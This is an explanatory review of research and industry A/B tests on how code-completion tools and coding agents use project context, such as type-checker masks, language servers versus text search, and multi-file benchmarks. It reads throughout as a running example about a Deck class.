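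The effects are worse when the checker rejects valid code. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) reran Mündler and colleagues' method with the same six models. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B passed the tests 82.3% of the time without the type checker and 72.3% with it. Its code also compiled less often with the checker, mainly because the model sometimes ran out of time or tokens before finishing.

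The checker doesn't support several ordinary TypeScript features, including user-defined types, most imports, and calls to functions defined later in the file. Biagiola and colleagues gave it 4,231 solutions by Gemma 2 2B that compiled, and it rejected 982. In one, the model would have called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, but the checker blocked the name after `is`. The model instead wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

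The two studies reached opposite conclusions largely because they applied the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every solution that compiled without the checker and used it to regenerate only the others, to imitate a checker that supports the whole language. Biagiola and colleagues used it for every solution. Regenerating only the failures seems the better choice in practice because the checker can't break code that already compiles, but it means waiting for a second attempt.

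Training Qwen2.5-32B to avoid the unsupported features also raised its score with the checker to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without the checker.

A mask can enforce syntax exactly. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that its mask blocks every token that would break the grammar and no others. Types are harder to enforce completely because their rules go beyond what such grammars can express.

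These results count against the TypeScript checker more than against Agrawal and colleagues' monitor. The monitor gets its names from a full language server, which handles imports and user-defined classes, and it raised the name score for every model they tested. But the monitor would still block a call to a method the programmer hasn't written yet.

### Masks and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Biagiola and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, a model from 2026, but only on syntax. It had to write settings files in TOML, a simple format that consists mostly of lines such as `port = 80`. The table gives exact match with no mask, with a mask that allows all valid TOML, and with a mask that wrongly forbids the optional space before the equals sign.

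| Model | No mask | Complete mask | Mask that forbids the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The newest model made almost no syntax errors, so the complete mask had almost nothing to correct. The faulty mask ruined its output, and most attempts timed out. A stronger model can therefore benefit less from a complete mask and still be just as vulnerable to a faulty one.

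Even a larger model can't correctly complete a name from another file unless it receives the name or can infer it. A mask and the prompt can each supply some of this information, and what they supply overlaps. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, the monitor added 13.1 points to SantaCoder's compilation score when the prompt held only the code before the cursor, and 9.4 points when it also held the code after the cursor and the relevant class definitions. The overlap was much larger for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in Python, where adding the imported files to the prompt cut the mask's gain in exact match from 7.0 points to 0.2. A strong current model that has `deck.py` in its prompt probably needs a mask even less, but the mask could still catch an invented name when the tool fails to include the right file.

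## What changes when the model can search the project itself

An inline completion tool has to choose what goes in the prompt before the model starts, but a coding agent can leave that choice to the model. The model writes a command, such as a search, and the agent's software runs it and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads the updated prompt and writes the next command.

For the line `card = self.deck.`, this loop might go as follows:

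1. The model searches for `class Deck` and finds it in `deck.py`.
2. It opens `deck.py` and reads `def draw(self):`.
3. If `Deck` inherits from `CardPile`, it opens that file too.
4. It writes `card = self.deck.draw()` in `game.py`.
5. It runs a type checker or the tests. If something fails, it reads the error message and goes back to an earlier step.

| Step | Failure it can repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
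| Search and open a file | Missing context | One turn each, plus the tokens of the output |
| Follow a definition | Missing context, and reasoning errors about chains of definitions | One turn per link |
| Compile or check types | Invented names, whether the context was missing or ignored | One turn, plus the time for the check |
| Run the tests | All three failures, if a test covers the case | One turn, plus the time for the tests |

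If the model skips the search and writes `deal()`, Python raises the error `'Deck' object has no attribute 'deal'`. The faulty `if card is None:` check causes an error only if a test empties the deck.

The error message contains only the wrong name, so the agent still has to look up the class to find the right one. *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this loop for writing whole classes. After a failed test, the model requested information such as a class's members or a method's signature, wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and tried again. With an older method that provided only the test results, the model could reason about the errors but lacked the context to fix them.

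Each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. If the first prompt has $H$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ more, $k$ turns process

$$kH + a\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more per turn, six turns process 19,500 tokens and a hundred turns process about 2.7 million. Prefix caching makes most of this cheap, but it doesn't remove the wait for each turn. At two seconds per turn, six turns take 12 seconds.

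### Searching instead of guessing

*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the loop by running the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without access to the project. The model had to list the files that needed to change for each of 105 bug reports and feature requests from three Python projects. The score is F1, calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high.

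| Set-up | F1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, description only | 0.199 | 1,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, description only | 0.362 | 1,000 |
| Haiku 4.5, exploring with Python commands | 0.598 | 320,000 |
| The same, in a better agent program | 0.677 | 650,000 |
| The same, with search and file tools added | 0.695 | 850,000 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra in OpenAI's agent Codex | 0.751 | 110,000 |

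Exploring the project helped Haiku far more than switching to the larger Sonnet would have. Without access to the project, 36% of the paths Haiku listed were source files that did not exist, the same kind of mistake as writing `deal()`. With search and file tools, this fell to 1%. The exploring versions also had different prompts and many more turns, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, not the effect of file access alone.

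The special search tools made little difference because Haiku wrote equivalent searches in Python when it didn't have them. Adding specialist agents for different parts of the project lowered F1 slightly, to 0.664.

Even GPT-6.1-Terra listed every changed source file in only 50 of the 105 tasks. Agents rarely predicted files that the fix had to create, and they often missed documentation that the task description didn't mention. Some of these misses may not matter, since a different correct fix could have changed different files.

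### Text search or a language server

Agents mostly search with grep or similar commands, which can't distinguish a call to `draw` from a comment about drawing. A language server can make that distinction. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found many claims that language servers save tokens but almost no measurements, and ran a small study with four versions of one agent:

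- text search only
- a language server only
- both, with a free choice between them
- both, with an instruction to try the language server first

All four could also open files. Xu planned a fifth version with a fixed map of the project's function headers but did not test it. The main measure was

$$\text{tokens to success} = \frac{\text{total tokens in successful runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}.$$

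This leaves out the tokens that failed runs use, so it needs to be read together with the success rate.

In the first task, models had to name the files to change for six bug reports in `requests`, a popular Python library for accessing websites. Each model tried each bug three times per version. The last column shows how often the model chose the language server for a lookup when it had both tools.

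| Model | Text search, tokens | Language server, tokens | Difference | Language server chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% | 6% |

Opus succeeded every time with either tool alone, and the 6% is only 51 tokens. The bug reports usually named the relevant function, so a text search found it quickly. Haiku, the weakest model, took more than 13 turns per task with text search because it was sidetracked by irrelevant matches, so the language server could save it more tokens. Xu gives no success rates for Sonnet and Haiku on this task, so their savings and losses are harder to interpret.

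The instruction to try the language server first had little effect on Opus, which made 51 text searches and only 4 language-server queries. Its success rate fell to 89%, but that is only two failures in 18 runs.

#### Finding every call

In the second task, the agent had to list every place that calls a given function. A language server should do well here, because it has a command for finding references. For Opus, it raised precision from 0.76 to 1.00, so the agent no longer listed any false calls. Recall stayed at about two thirds in all four versions. F1 started at 0.706 for all three models and rose to 0.778 for Opus, 0.789 for Sonnet, and 0.719 for Haiku. Opus used 19% more tokens and Sonnet 12% more, while Haiku used 7% fewer.

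Opus used more tokens because the language server returned only file names and line numbers, so the agent opened the files to check each call. Text search shows the matching line immediately.

Xu attributes the low recall to agents that stop looking too soon. The scoring may also contribute. It compares the agent's list of calls with a language server's references, which normally include import lines as well as calls. If Xu did not remove the import lines, an agent that correctly left them out would lose recall. That would explain why three very different models got the same F1 with text search, and why both tools scored 1.00 on the one function used in only one file.

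When the models could choose freely, they used the language server for 45% to 57% of lookups on this task, compared with at most 6% on the first. Their choices seem to depend partly on how useful it is. But with both tools, Opus scored only 0.706, the same as with text search alone.

#### Ambiguous names

The benefit depended on how distinctive the function names were. Xu repeated the second task on two TypeScript projects, `remeda` and `hono`. The function names in `remeda` are distinctive, but Xu deliberately chose functions from `hono` that have common names, such as `html` and `stream`.

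| Project | Precision with text search | F1 with text search | F1 with language server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requests` | 0.76 | 0.706 | 0.778 |
| `remeda` | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| `hono` | 0.51 | 0.451 | 0.697 |

In `hono`, the language server also saved 12% of the tokens, because the agent had fewer false matches to check. Within that project, it helped more with functions for which text searches led the agent to list more wrong calls. Only 7% of the calls the agent listed for `parseAccept` after text searches were correct, and the language server raised F1 by 0.55. It added nothing for `decodeBase64`, because all the calls listed after text searches were already correct.

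Some of this relationship follows from the formula for F1. If a language server brings precision close to 1 and leaves recall unchanged, F1 has to rise more where precision was lower. But the agent could have avoided the low precision by opening the files and discarding the false matches. By this measure, a language server would be useful for finding `draw` in a project that also draws graphics.

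#### Renaming a function

Xu also had Opus rename six functions, each used in two to six files.

| Tools | Successful renames | Files fully updated | Files opened per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 100% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Language server, locations only | 67% | 93.0% | 15.2 |
| Language server, with the surrounding lines | 83% | 95.8% | 3.2 |

According to Xu's abstract, the location-only version failed three quarters of the renames, but in the detailed results it failed a third. Showing the surrounding lines removed half of those failures and most of the extra file reading. The remaining failures all involved one function, `default_hooks`, whose old name remained in a comment. A language server doesn't count a comment as a reference, but Xu's check searched for the old name as text and counted any match as a failure. The program would still have run, so this result overstates the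 practical advantage of text search.

These figures also depend on careful preparation. Xu had to replace one Python language server because it found only 5 of about 15 references to a function. The replacement found 14, but only after Xu had opened all the source files. Preparing it took about 15 seconds for a library with 19 files. Before that, it returned only the definition, with no warning that the list was incomplete. An agent that uses such a list too early could rename `draw` in `deck.py` and leave the old name in `game.py`.

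On six single-file bug fixes, text search alone also did best, with a pass rate of 83%, compared with 58% when the agent had both tools.

Xu worked alone and used five or six tasks per experiment, a few small libraries, and models from one company. The models had probably seen these libraries in training. The ambiguous-name result is the most convincing because it appears across several functions and has a clear cause. The token percentages could change a lot with more tasks.

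### A larger test with a trained agent

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-server tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests that check the fix. Its tools could find definitions and references, list what a file contains, and show which functions call a given function.

They first added the tools to agents based on two existing models. With the tools, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 70.4% of issues, up from 68.4%, and its average number of turns fell from 82.0 to 77.0. GLM-4.7 solved 67.6%, up from 66.2%, and its average fell from 97.3 to 94.4 turns. A gain of two points is only ten more issues solved, so chance could explain the higher success rates.

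Song and colleagues then trained their own agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on examples of successful runs that used the tools.

| Measure | Before | After training with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Turns per issue | 111.2 | 91.7 |
| Input tokens per issue | 5.55 million | 4.23 million |
| Output tokens per issue | 32,500 | 27,200 |

Input fell by 24%, mostly because the agent took fewer turns. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole drop to the tools, because the extra training also changed the agent's behaviour. Separating the two effects would require a third agent with the same amount of extra training but no language-server tools.

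This result differs from Xu's partly because the runs were much longer. Opus made about three searches per run in Xu's first task, so there was little to save. An agent that takes 100 turns resends tens of thousands of tokens each turn, so avoiding even a few turns saves enough tokens for many lookups.

In one of Song and colleagues' cases, the method `swap_dims` changed the original data when it should have changed only a copy. The agent followed the definitions to a method that returned the original object instead of a copy, and fixed the bug in 57 steps. Another agent, which relied on text search, failed after 91 steps. The example shows how following definitions can correct a mistaken assumption about what a method does, but the two agents also differed in ways other than their search tools.

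### Learning from compilers and tests

Feedback from these tools can also help train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding an agent after each step, based on whether the number of reported errors fell, the tool's confidence that it found the intended name, and the safety of the edit. An agent that replaced `deal()` with `draw()` would get credit before any test ran. The abstract reports no results from training an agent this way.

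The evidence for rewards based on tests is better. Song and colleagues' agent solved 57.8% of issues after learning from successful runs by other models. Reinforcement learning with test results raised this to 61.4%, before they added the language-server tools. After this training, the agent also ran more commands, made more edits and took more turns, so part of the gain may come from longer runs.

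Running code can provide information that no file contains. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierRefactor*, asked agents to make existing code faster without changing what it did. When the researchers gave the agents measured running times over several rounds, the share of tasks with a verified improvement rose from 16.0% to 40.0%. Without those measurements, agents often relied on their own unreliable timings.

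Tests are less useful if the agent writes them itself and misunderstands the code. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) checked agents' tests by breaking the code the tests were supposed to cover. In one task, they replaced the body of a function that processes email with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested only a case in which the function had nothing to do, so its test still passed.

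### Changes that span many files

SWE-bench Verified provides little evidence about large changes because 86% of its fixes affect a single file. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu et al., 2026) collects 170 refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The original changes affected an average of 11.5 source files, and the best model tested completed 41.2% of the tasks. Failed attempts took more turns, but they changed fewer files than the original programmers had. The agents had time to look further but either did not find the remaining files or did not identify them as needing changes.

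Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar problem in 70 refactoring tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% and GPT-5.4 completed 44.3%, and even the best models sometimes missed calls that needed updating. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if only the tests had counted. Most of the difference came from a checklist, graded by another model, that also required agents to remove old code and finish the reorganisation. Some of these omissions would make a project harder to maintain without breaking it.

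More recent models do fairly well on changes that involve several projects. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 171 such tasks in *CrossSWE*. In one, a login service had to keep several cookies as a list, and a separate web gateway had to send each one on individually. To confirm that a task needed all of its changes, the researchers kept it only if the tests passed with all the new versions together and failed with every other combination of old and new versions.

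| Model | Tasks solved | Steps | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 33 | 1.0 million | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 153 | 17.5 million | $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29 | 1.3 million | $0.52 |

The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues classified 44.2% of the failures as inconsistencies between projects, the most common type. But coordinating changes may be less of an obstacle than that suggests, because GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate was 64.6% when it had to change one of two projects, only 6 points higher than when it had to change both. Many of the tasks with inconsistent changes would therefore probably have failed even if just one project had needed changes.

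*WideSWE* (2026) also reports that agents do not reliably apply a shared requirement across all the affected projects. Links between projects are fairly common. About 6% of the 1.7 million proposed changes in the study referred to another project in the same group.

In real projects, developers accept larger changes by agents less often. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to improve performance and found that developers accepted 62% of local fixes, 57% of those that spanned two files and 51% of those that spanned three or more. Larger changes are harder to review, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that those changes contained more mistakes.

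### Thoroughness and speed

For a single name such as `draw`, an agent removes most of the limit, because it can find the definition with one search and a wrong guess usually causes an error. For larger changes, success depends more on whether the agent finds all the relevant code and uses it.

*ContextBench* (2026) measures both on real programming tasks for which experts marked the necessary code. The table gives results for 500 of these tasks. An agent had to declare which code it considered essential before submitting its fix. The last column scores how much of the retrieved code the agent left out of that selection.

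| Model | Necessary lines found | Tasks solved | Drop in final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 53.0% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 47.2% | 0.18 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 40.2% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 36.4% | 0.43 |

The two models that found more of the code solved more tasks and kept more of what they found. Leaving code out of the final selection suggests that ignored context remains a problem even when the model chooses what to read, though it doesn't prove that the model ignored that code. More elaborate search software didn't help much. GPT-5 solved 47.2% of the tasks with simple shell commands and between 45.2% and 51.2% with four more complex agents. All the models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough.

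An agent is still too slow to replace inline completion. Even at one second per turn, opening `deck.py` and then writing the line would take two seconds, five times as long as a typical Copilot suggestion.

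## What completion tools in daily use show

A completion tool in an editor works under conditions that benchmarks rarely reproduce. It has a few hundred milliseconds to respond, the code around the cursor is often only partly edited, and programmers can ignore its suggestions. The tool's maker can count how many suggestions programmers accept but usually can't tell whether the accepted code was correct.

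Much of the published evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a tool and compares the groups. These tests measure the combined effect of all the differences between the versions, and few published tests changed only the context.

### Checking suggestions against the whole project

In 2022, Google's internal completion model had about 500 million parameters and received only the 1,000 to 2,000 tokens around the cursor. Google had trained it on the company's own code, so it could have learned many internal names, but not those that programmers had added since. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, describe how Google combined the model with code analysis that had access to the full repository:

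- When the editor listed the valid names at the cursor, the model's three best guesses among them moved to the top.
- When the model wrote whole lines, the analysis checked that the names existed, that calls had the right number of arguments, and that the types fitted.
- When the programmer highlighted a name in the list, the model wrote the rest of the line after it.

In the card game, the third method would let the programmer pick `draw` from the list, so the model wouldn't have to predict the name. The model typically took about 40 milliseconds, and the whole process, including the checks, had a limit of 100 milliseconds.

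About 8% of the model's suggestions in Go contained compilation errors, and the checks removed 80% of those. In the six weeks after Google introduced the checks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.3 in languages without them. Removing bad suggestions directly explains only a small part of this difference. The checks dropped about 6.4% of the suggestions in Go, so even if programmers would have rejected all of them, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about 7%. Tabachnyk and Nikolov suggest that programmers came to trust the tool more, but the languages with and without checks may also have differed in other ways.

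More than 10,000 Google developers used the combined system over three months. They accepted 25% of single-line suggestions, and the time between their builds and tests was 6% shorter than in a control group. These figures measure the effect of the model and the analysis together. Google later withdrew a claim that developers also switched context less often, because it could not confirm the effect statistically.

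JetBrains had much less computing power to work with, because its tool runs entirely on the programmer's own machine. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python model with 100 million parameters. The whole tool could use only 20% to 40% as much memory as the editor. To make the most of such a small model, the tool removes comments before the model reads the code, so a comment such as `# draw a card` can't help. It also limits suggestions to one line. According to *Context Composing for Full Line Code Completion* (2024), JetBrains' users often find single lines handy and need longer suggestions only in some situations.

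The tool shows only syntactically correct code. `self.deck.deal()` is syntactically correct, so the tool could still show it, whereas Google's check for missing names would catch it. In A/B tests with users of early versions, the share of Python code that came from completion was 1.3 times as high with the new tool as with ordinary completion alone. The tests compared completion with and without the model, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

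Microsoft uses a compiler during training. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, the model received no reward for an edit that made working code fail to compile. This training may make the model less error-prone in general, but it can't teach the model which methods a user's own `Deck` class has.

### Adding code from other files

Google has since tested the effect of context more directly with a newer tool, described in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026). The tool accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens. It adds recent edits from all open files to the prompt, followed by passages from those files that share words with the code around the cursor. The search ignores capitals and matches parts of names, so `ComputeAnnualBalance` matches `annual_balance`. Each passage comes with the header of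 the class or function that contains it. If the tool selected `def draw(self):`, it would also include `class Deck:`, so the prompt would show which class the method belongs to.

Google tested this way of choosing and presenting context for two weeks, with more than 2,500 developers in each group. The acceptance rate rose by 5%, and the share of code that came from completion rose by 11%. But the longer prompts raised the median response time by 46%, and the tool showed 5% fewer suggestions. Because the drop in suggestions roughly offsets the higher acceptance rate, developers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, but longer ones.

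This is good evidence that context helps in real work, and the gain already accounts for slower responses. But the tool searches only open files, so the result doesn't measure how much a whole project's code would help. If `deck.py` is closed, for example, the tool can't add its definition of `draw` to the prompt this way.

ByteDance's completion system searches further. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContextModule*, describe three sources of additional code:

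- **Recently viewed code.** The tool takes the last five files the programmer looked at, cuts them into passages, and picks the ones where the programmer clicked most.
- **Similar code.** It searches an index of up to 3,000 files for passages that share words with the code near the cursor. Files in the current folder come first, then those in subfolders and parent folders.
- **Definitions.** It looks up the functions and data structures that the current code uses in a graph of the project, which it updates as the programmer types.

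ByteDance first tried using a language server to look up definitions, but it typically took several hundred milliseconds and sometimes returned the wrong information. The graph returns a definition within 50 milliseconds, and the search for similar code takes less than 80.

Guan and colleagues tested each source separately with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The table shows their results for Go. A completion counts as correct even if the model keeps writing after the right answer.

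| Added code | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently viewed | Real completion requests | 22.35% | 24.15% |
| Similar | Gaps in finished code | 44.93% | 54.50% |
| Definitions | Arguments of a call | 7.58% | 9.34% |
| Definitions | Values for a new data structure | 6.17% | 17.41% |
| Definitions | Function bodies | 24.10% | 25.75% |

Only the first row comes from real requests, and its gain is among the smallest. The test for similar code excluded answers that already appeared in the current file, which made other files more useful than usual. Some of the differences between rows therefore come from how the researchers chose the tasks.

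In one case from real use, the completion required a method of a structure called `Mapper`, and the model wrote `LineColumnForPosition`, which doesn't exist. With the definition in the prompt, it wrote the correct name, `LineAndColumn`. In another case, the completion required the path to an image. The model made up a path when the prompt left out recently viewed code, but with that code included, it used `examples/slide.jpg`, which the programmer had just worked with in a different file.

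When ByteDance added the three sources to its own system one after another, the acceptance rate rose by 7.1%, then 6.3%, then 4.9%. If these gains compound, they total 19%, while Guan and colleagues estimate an overall gain of more than 15%. They did not test the sources separately in the live system, so the 4.9% shows only the gain from adding definitions to the other two. That gain might have been higher if definitions had been added first.

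### How far Copilot's suggestions reach

When Microsoft introduced "long-distance" suggestions in Copilot, they could appear anywhere in the same file. Suggestions in other files were still only planned in February 2026. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a system in which one model predicted the line where the programmer would make the next change and another wrote the edit.

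At first, the location model suggested jumps too often, because its training data had too few examples in which the right choice was to stay on the current line. After Microsoft added more of these examples, programmers in an A/B test wrote 23% more code with Copilot's edit suggestions when these could be far from the cursor. They also rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Further training rewarded the model for predicting where the programmer's cursor went next, which Duvvur and colleagues say reduced rejections and increased the amount of code written. However, because the reward depended on where programmers actually went, the model got no reward for pointing to a call that someone forgot to update.

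By September, Microsoft had replaced its separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits with a single one. The old system always tried completion first and sometimes needed four model calls in a row. In an example from Visual Studio Code, a programmer writing a program about feeding penguins has typed `class Fa`. The old system completes this to `FastingPenguin`, while the new model changes it to `Fish`. The new model can also suggest several edits at once, each with a file path and line number. After the programmer accepts one, the editor can show the next without another model call. Paid Copilot users can now use the model in Visual Studio Code, according to *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

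Completion tools can now suggest edits far from the cursor, even in another file, but only in code that the prompt contains. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* classifies an edit as invalid if its file or line number isn't in the prompt. Beyond the current file, the prompt mostly contains recently viewed code. If someone renames `draw` in `deck.py`, a call in a file that nobody has opened for a month keeps the old name until the programmer, a type checker or a test finds it.

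The published results don't separate suggested edits in other files from those in the current file, so they don't show how often suggestions for other files appear or how good they are. None of the A/B tests varied how much code from other files the model received.

### A whole-project index for C++

Microsoft's C++ tools give Copilot's command-line agent, but not its inline completion, access to the whole project. *Faster C++ code intelligence for Copilot CLI with Whole Codebase Indexing* (Akinci, 2026) describes a language server that keeps a permanent index of a project's definitions, references, types and included files. An agent can use the index to find every call to a function without reanalysing the files for each search. Several agents on the same project can share one index.

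The server needs a file that describes how each part of the project is compiled. Building the index for the first time takes longer in large projects and temporarily uses more memory. After that, the server updates the index as the code changes.

An agent that searches before the index is complete could miss references, as Xu found with a Python language server, but a programmer can check indexing progress with a command. Akinci expects faster searches and broader context, which makes sense given the design, though faster searches don't necessarily make edits more correct.

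### What acceptance rates measure

Google increased its acceptance rate far more by changing how it reused suggestions than by adding context. If the model suggests `draw()` and the programmer types `d`, the new cache keeps the first suggestion and offers the remaining `raw()` instead of waiting for a new response that might be different. The table compares the two changes, using figures from Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues.

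| Change | Acceptance rate | Share of code from completion | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing suggestions | +17% | +41% | −9% |
| Adding context | +5% | +11% | +46% |

The cache gave the model no new information about the project. Programmers accepted more suggestions because they appeared in time and didn't keep changing. If a company had introduced the cache and context from other files together, it could easily have credited the context with much of the gain.

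These measures also depend on how a company defines them. Google counts a rejection only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds, so suggestions that disappear sooner don't lower the acceptance rate. For the same Google developers over the same four weeks in March 2025, completion produced 28.7% of the code when pasted text was counted in the total and 70.6% when it wasn't. Google published both figures, but a company advertising its tool could publish only the higher one.

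Microsoft's A/B tests show how much the editor can affect the results. The first two rows of the table compare the new Copilot model with the previous two-model system. The third row compares the new model with and without an editor change that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. The last column counts characters that programmers accepted and kept for 30 seconds.

| Change | Accepted suggestions | Dismissed suggestions | Characters kept |
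|---|---|---|---|
| New model only | +2.9% | +12.2% | −13.3% |
| New model and four editor changes | +4.4% | −10.1% | −3.3% |
| One of the editor changes, same model | −1.5% | −22.4% | +1.4% |

Without the editor changes, the new model scored worse than the old system on two of the three measures. The changes reduced dismissals even though the same model produced the suggestions, so the number of dismissals depends on how the editor presents suggestions as well as on the code.

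None of the changes in accepted suggestions was statistically significant. The 10.1% drop in dismissals just reached the usual threshold, but not after correcting for the 12 measures in the test. Microsoft also tested 24 versions of the model and reported results from the same experiments it used to choose among them, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

Some errors hardly show up in these numbers. Two earlier versions of the model passed Microsoft's benchmarks and A/B tests, but employees who tried them found edits in the wrong place and duplicated code. Across the versions, scores on a completion benchmark that runs tests were only weakly related to how much code users kept (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match in order). The true relationship could be stronger, since each group had at most ten experiments. But the benchmark consists of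 short problems that don't involve a project, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how well a model handles other files.

Acceptance seems to matter to programmers. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) found that how productive Copilot users felt was more closely related to their acceptance rate than to whether the code stayed in the project. The acceptance rate also includes wrong suggestions, such as a call to `remaining()` where `draw()` was needed, which a programmer may accept as a useful starting point or without noticing the error.

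GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. For a later completion model, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate, 20% more accepted and kept characters, and 35% lower latency. Counting kept characters excludes suggestions that programmers accept and immediately delete. However, it favours longer suggestions and doesn't test whether the code works. Because the new model was also faster, these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from better predictions.

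### What developers report

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a survey in which Microsoft asked about 200 of the most active users in an internal test to compare the new Copilot model's suggestions with those of previous weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 3 noticed an improvement and 22 noticed no difference. Visual Studio Code's September 2026 announcement was more positive, reporting "measurable improvements in user satisfaction" with the model.

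Sixteen people also described problems or improvements they wanted. The most common complaint, from six of them, was about the editor, such as suggestions that appeared during typing or took over the Tab key. Two said suggestions were sometimes missing where an edit seemed obvious. Microsoft did not list missing project code among the themes, but users may not be able to identify it as a cause, because they can recognize that `deal()` is wrong without knowing whether `deck.py` was in the prompt.

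Some of what a model needs to know may not be in any file. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied this kind of work in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

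METR listed unwritten knowledge of the projects as one of several likely reasons. One developer explained that the team knew what data the code would have to handle and which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working, but the model lacked this information. A tool can't find such knowledge by searching the repository unless someone has written it down there.

Random assignment makes the slowdown fairly convincing for these developers and tools, but METR did not vary how much project context the models had. The explanation for the slowdown therefore depends on participants' accounts, and they had wrongly believed that the tools made them faster. The trial also covered chat and agents, so it provides little evidence about inline completion alone.

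METR's later results, published in February 2026, suggest a speed-up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new participants, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably makes AI look less helpful than it was. The tools had improved in several ways since the first trial, so the difference in results doesn't show whether they had become better at using project context.
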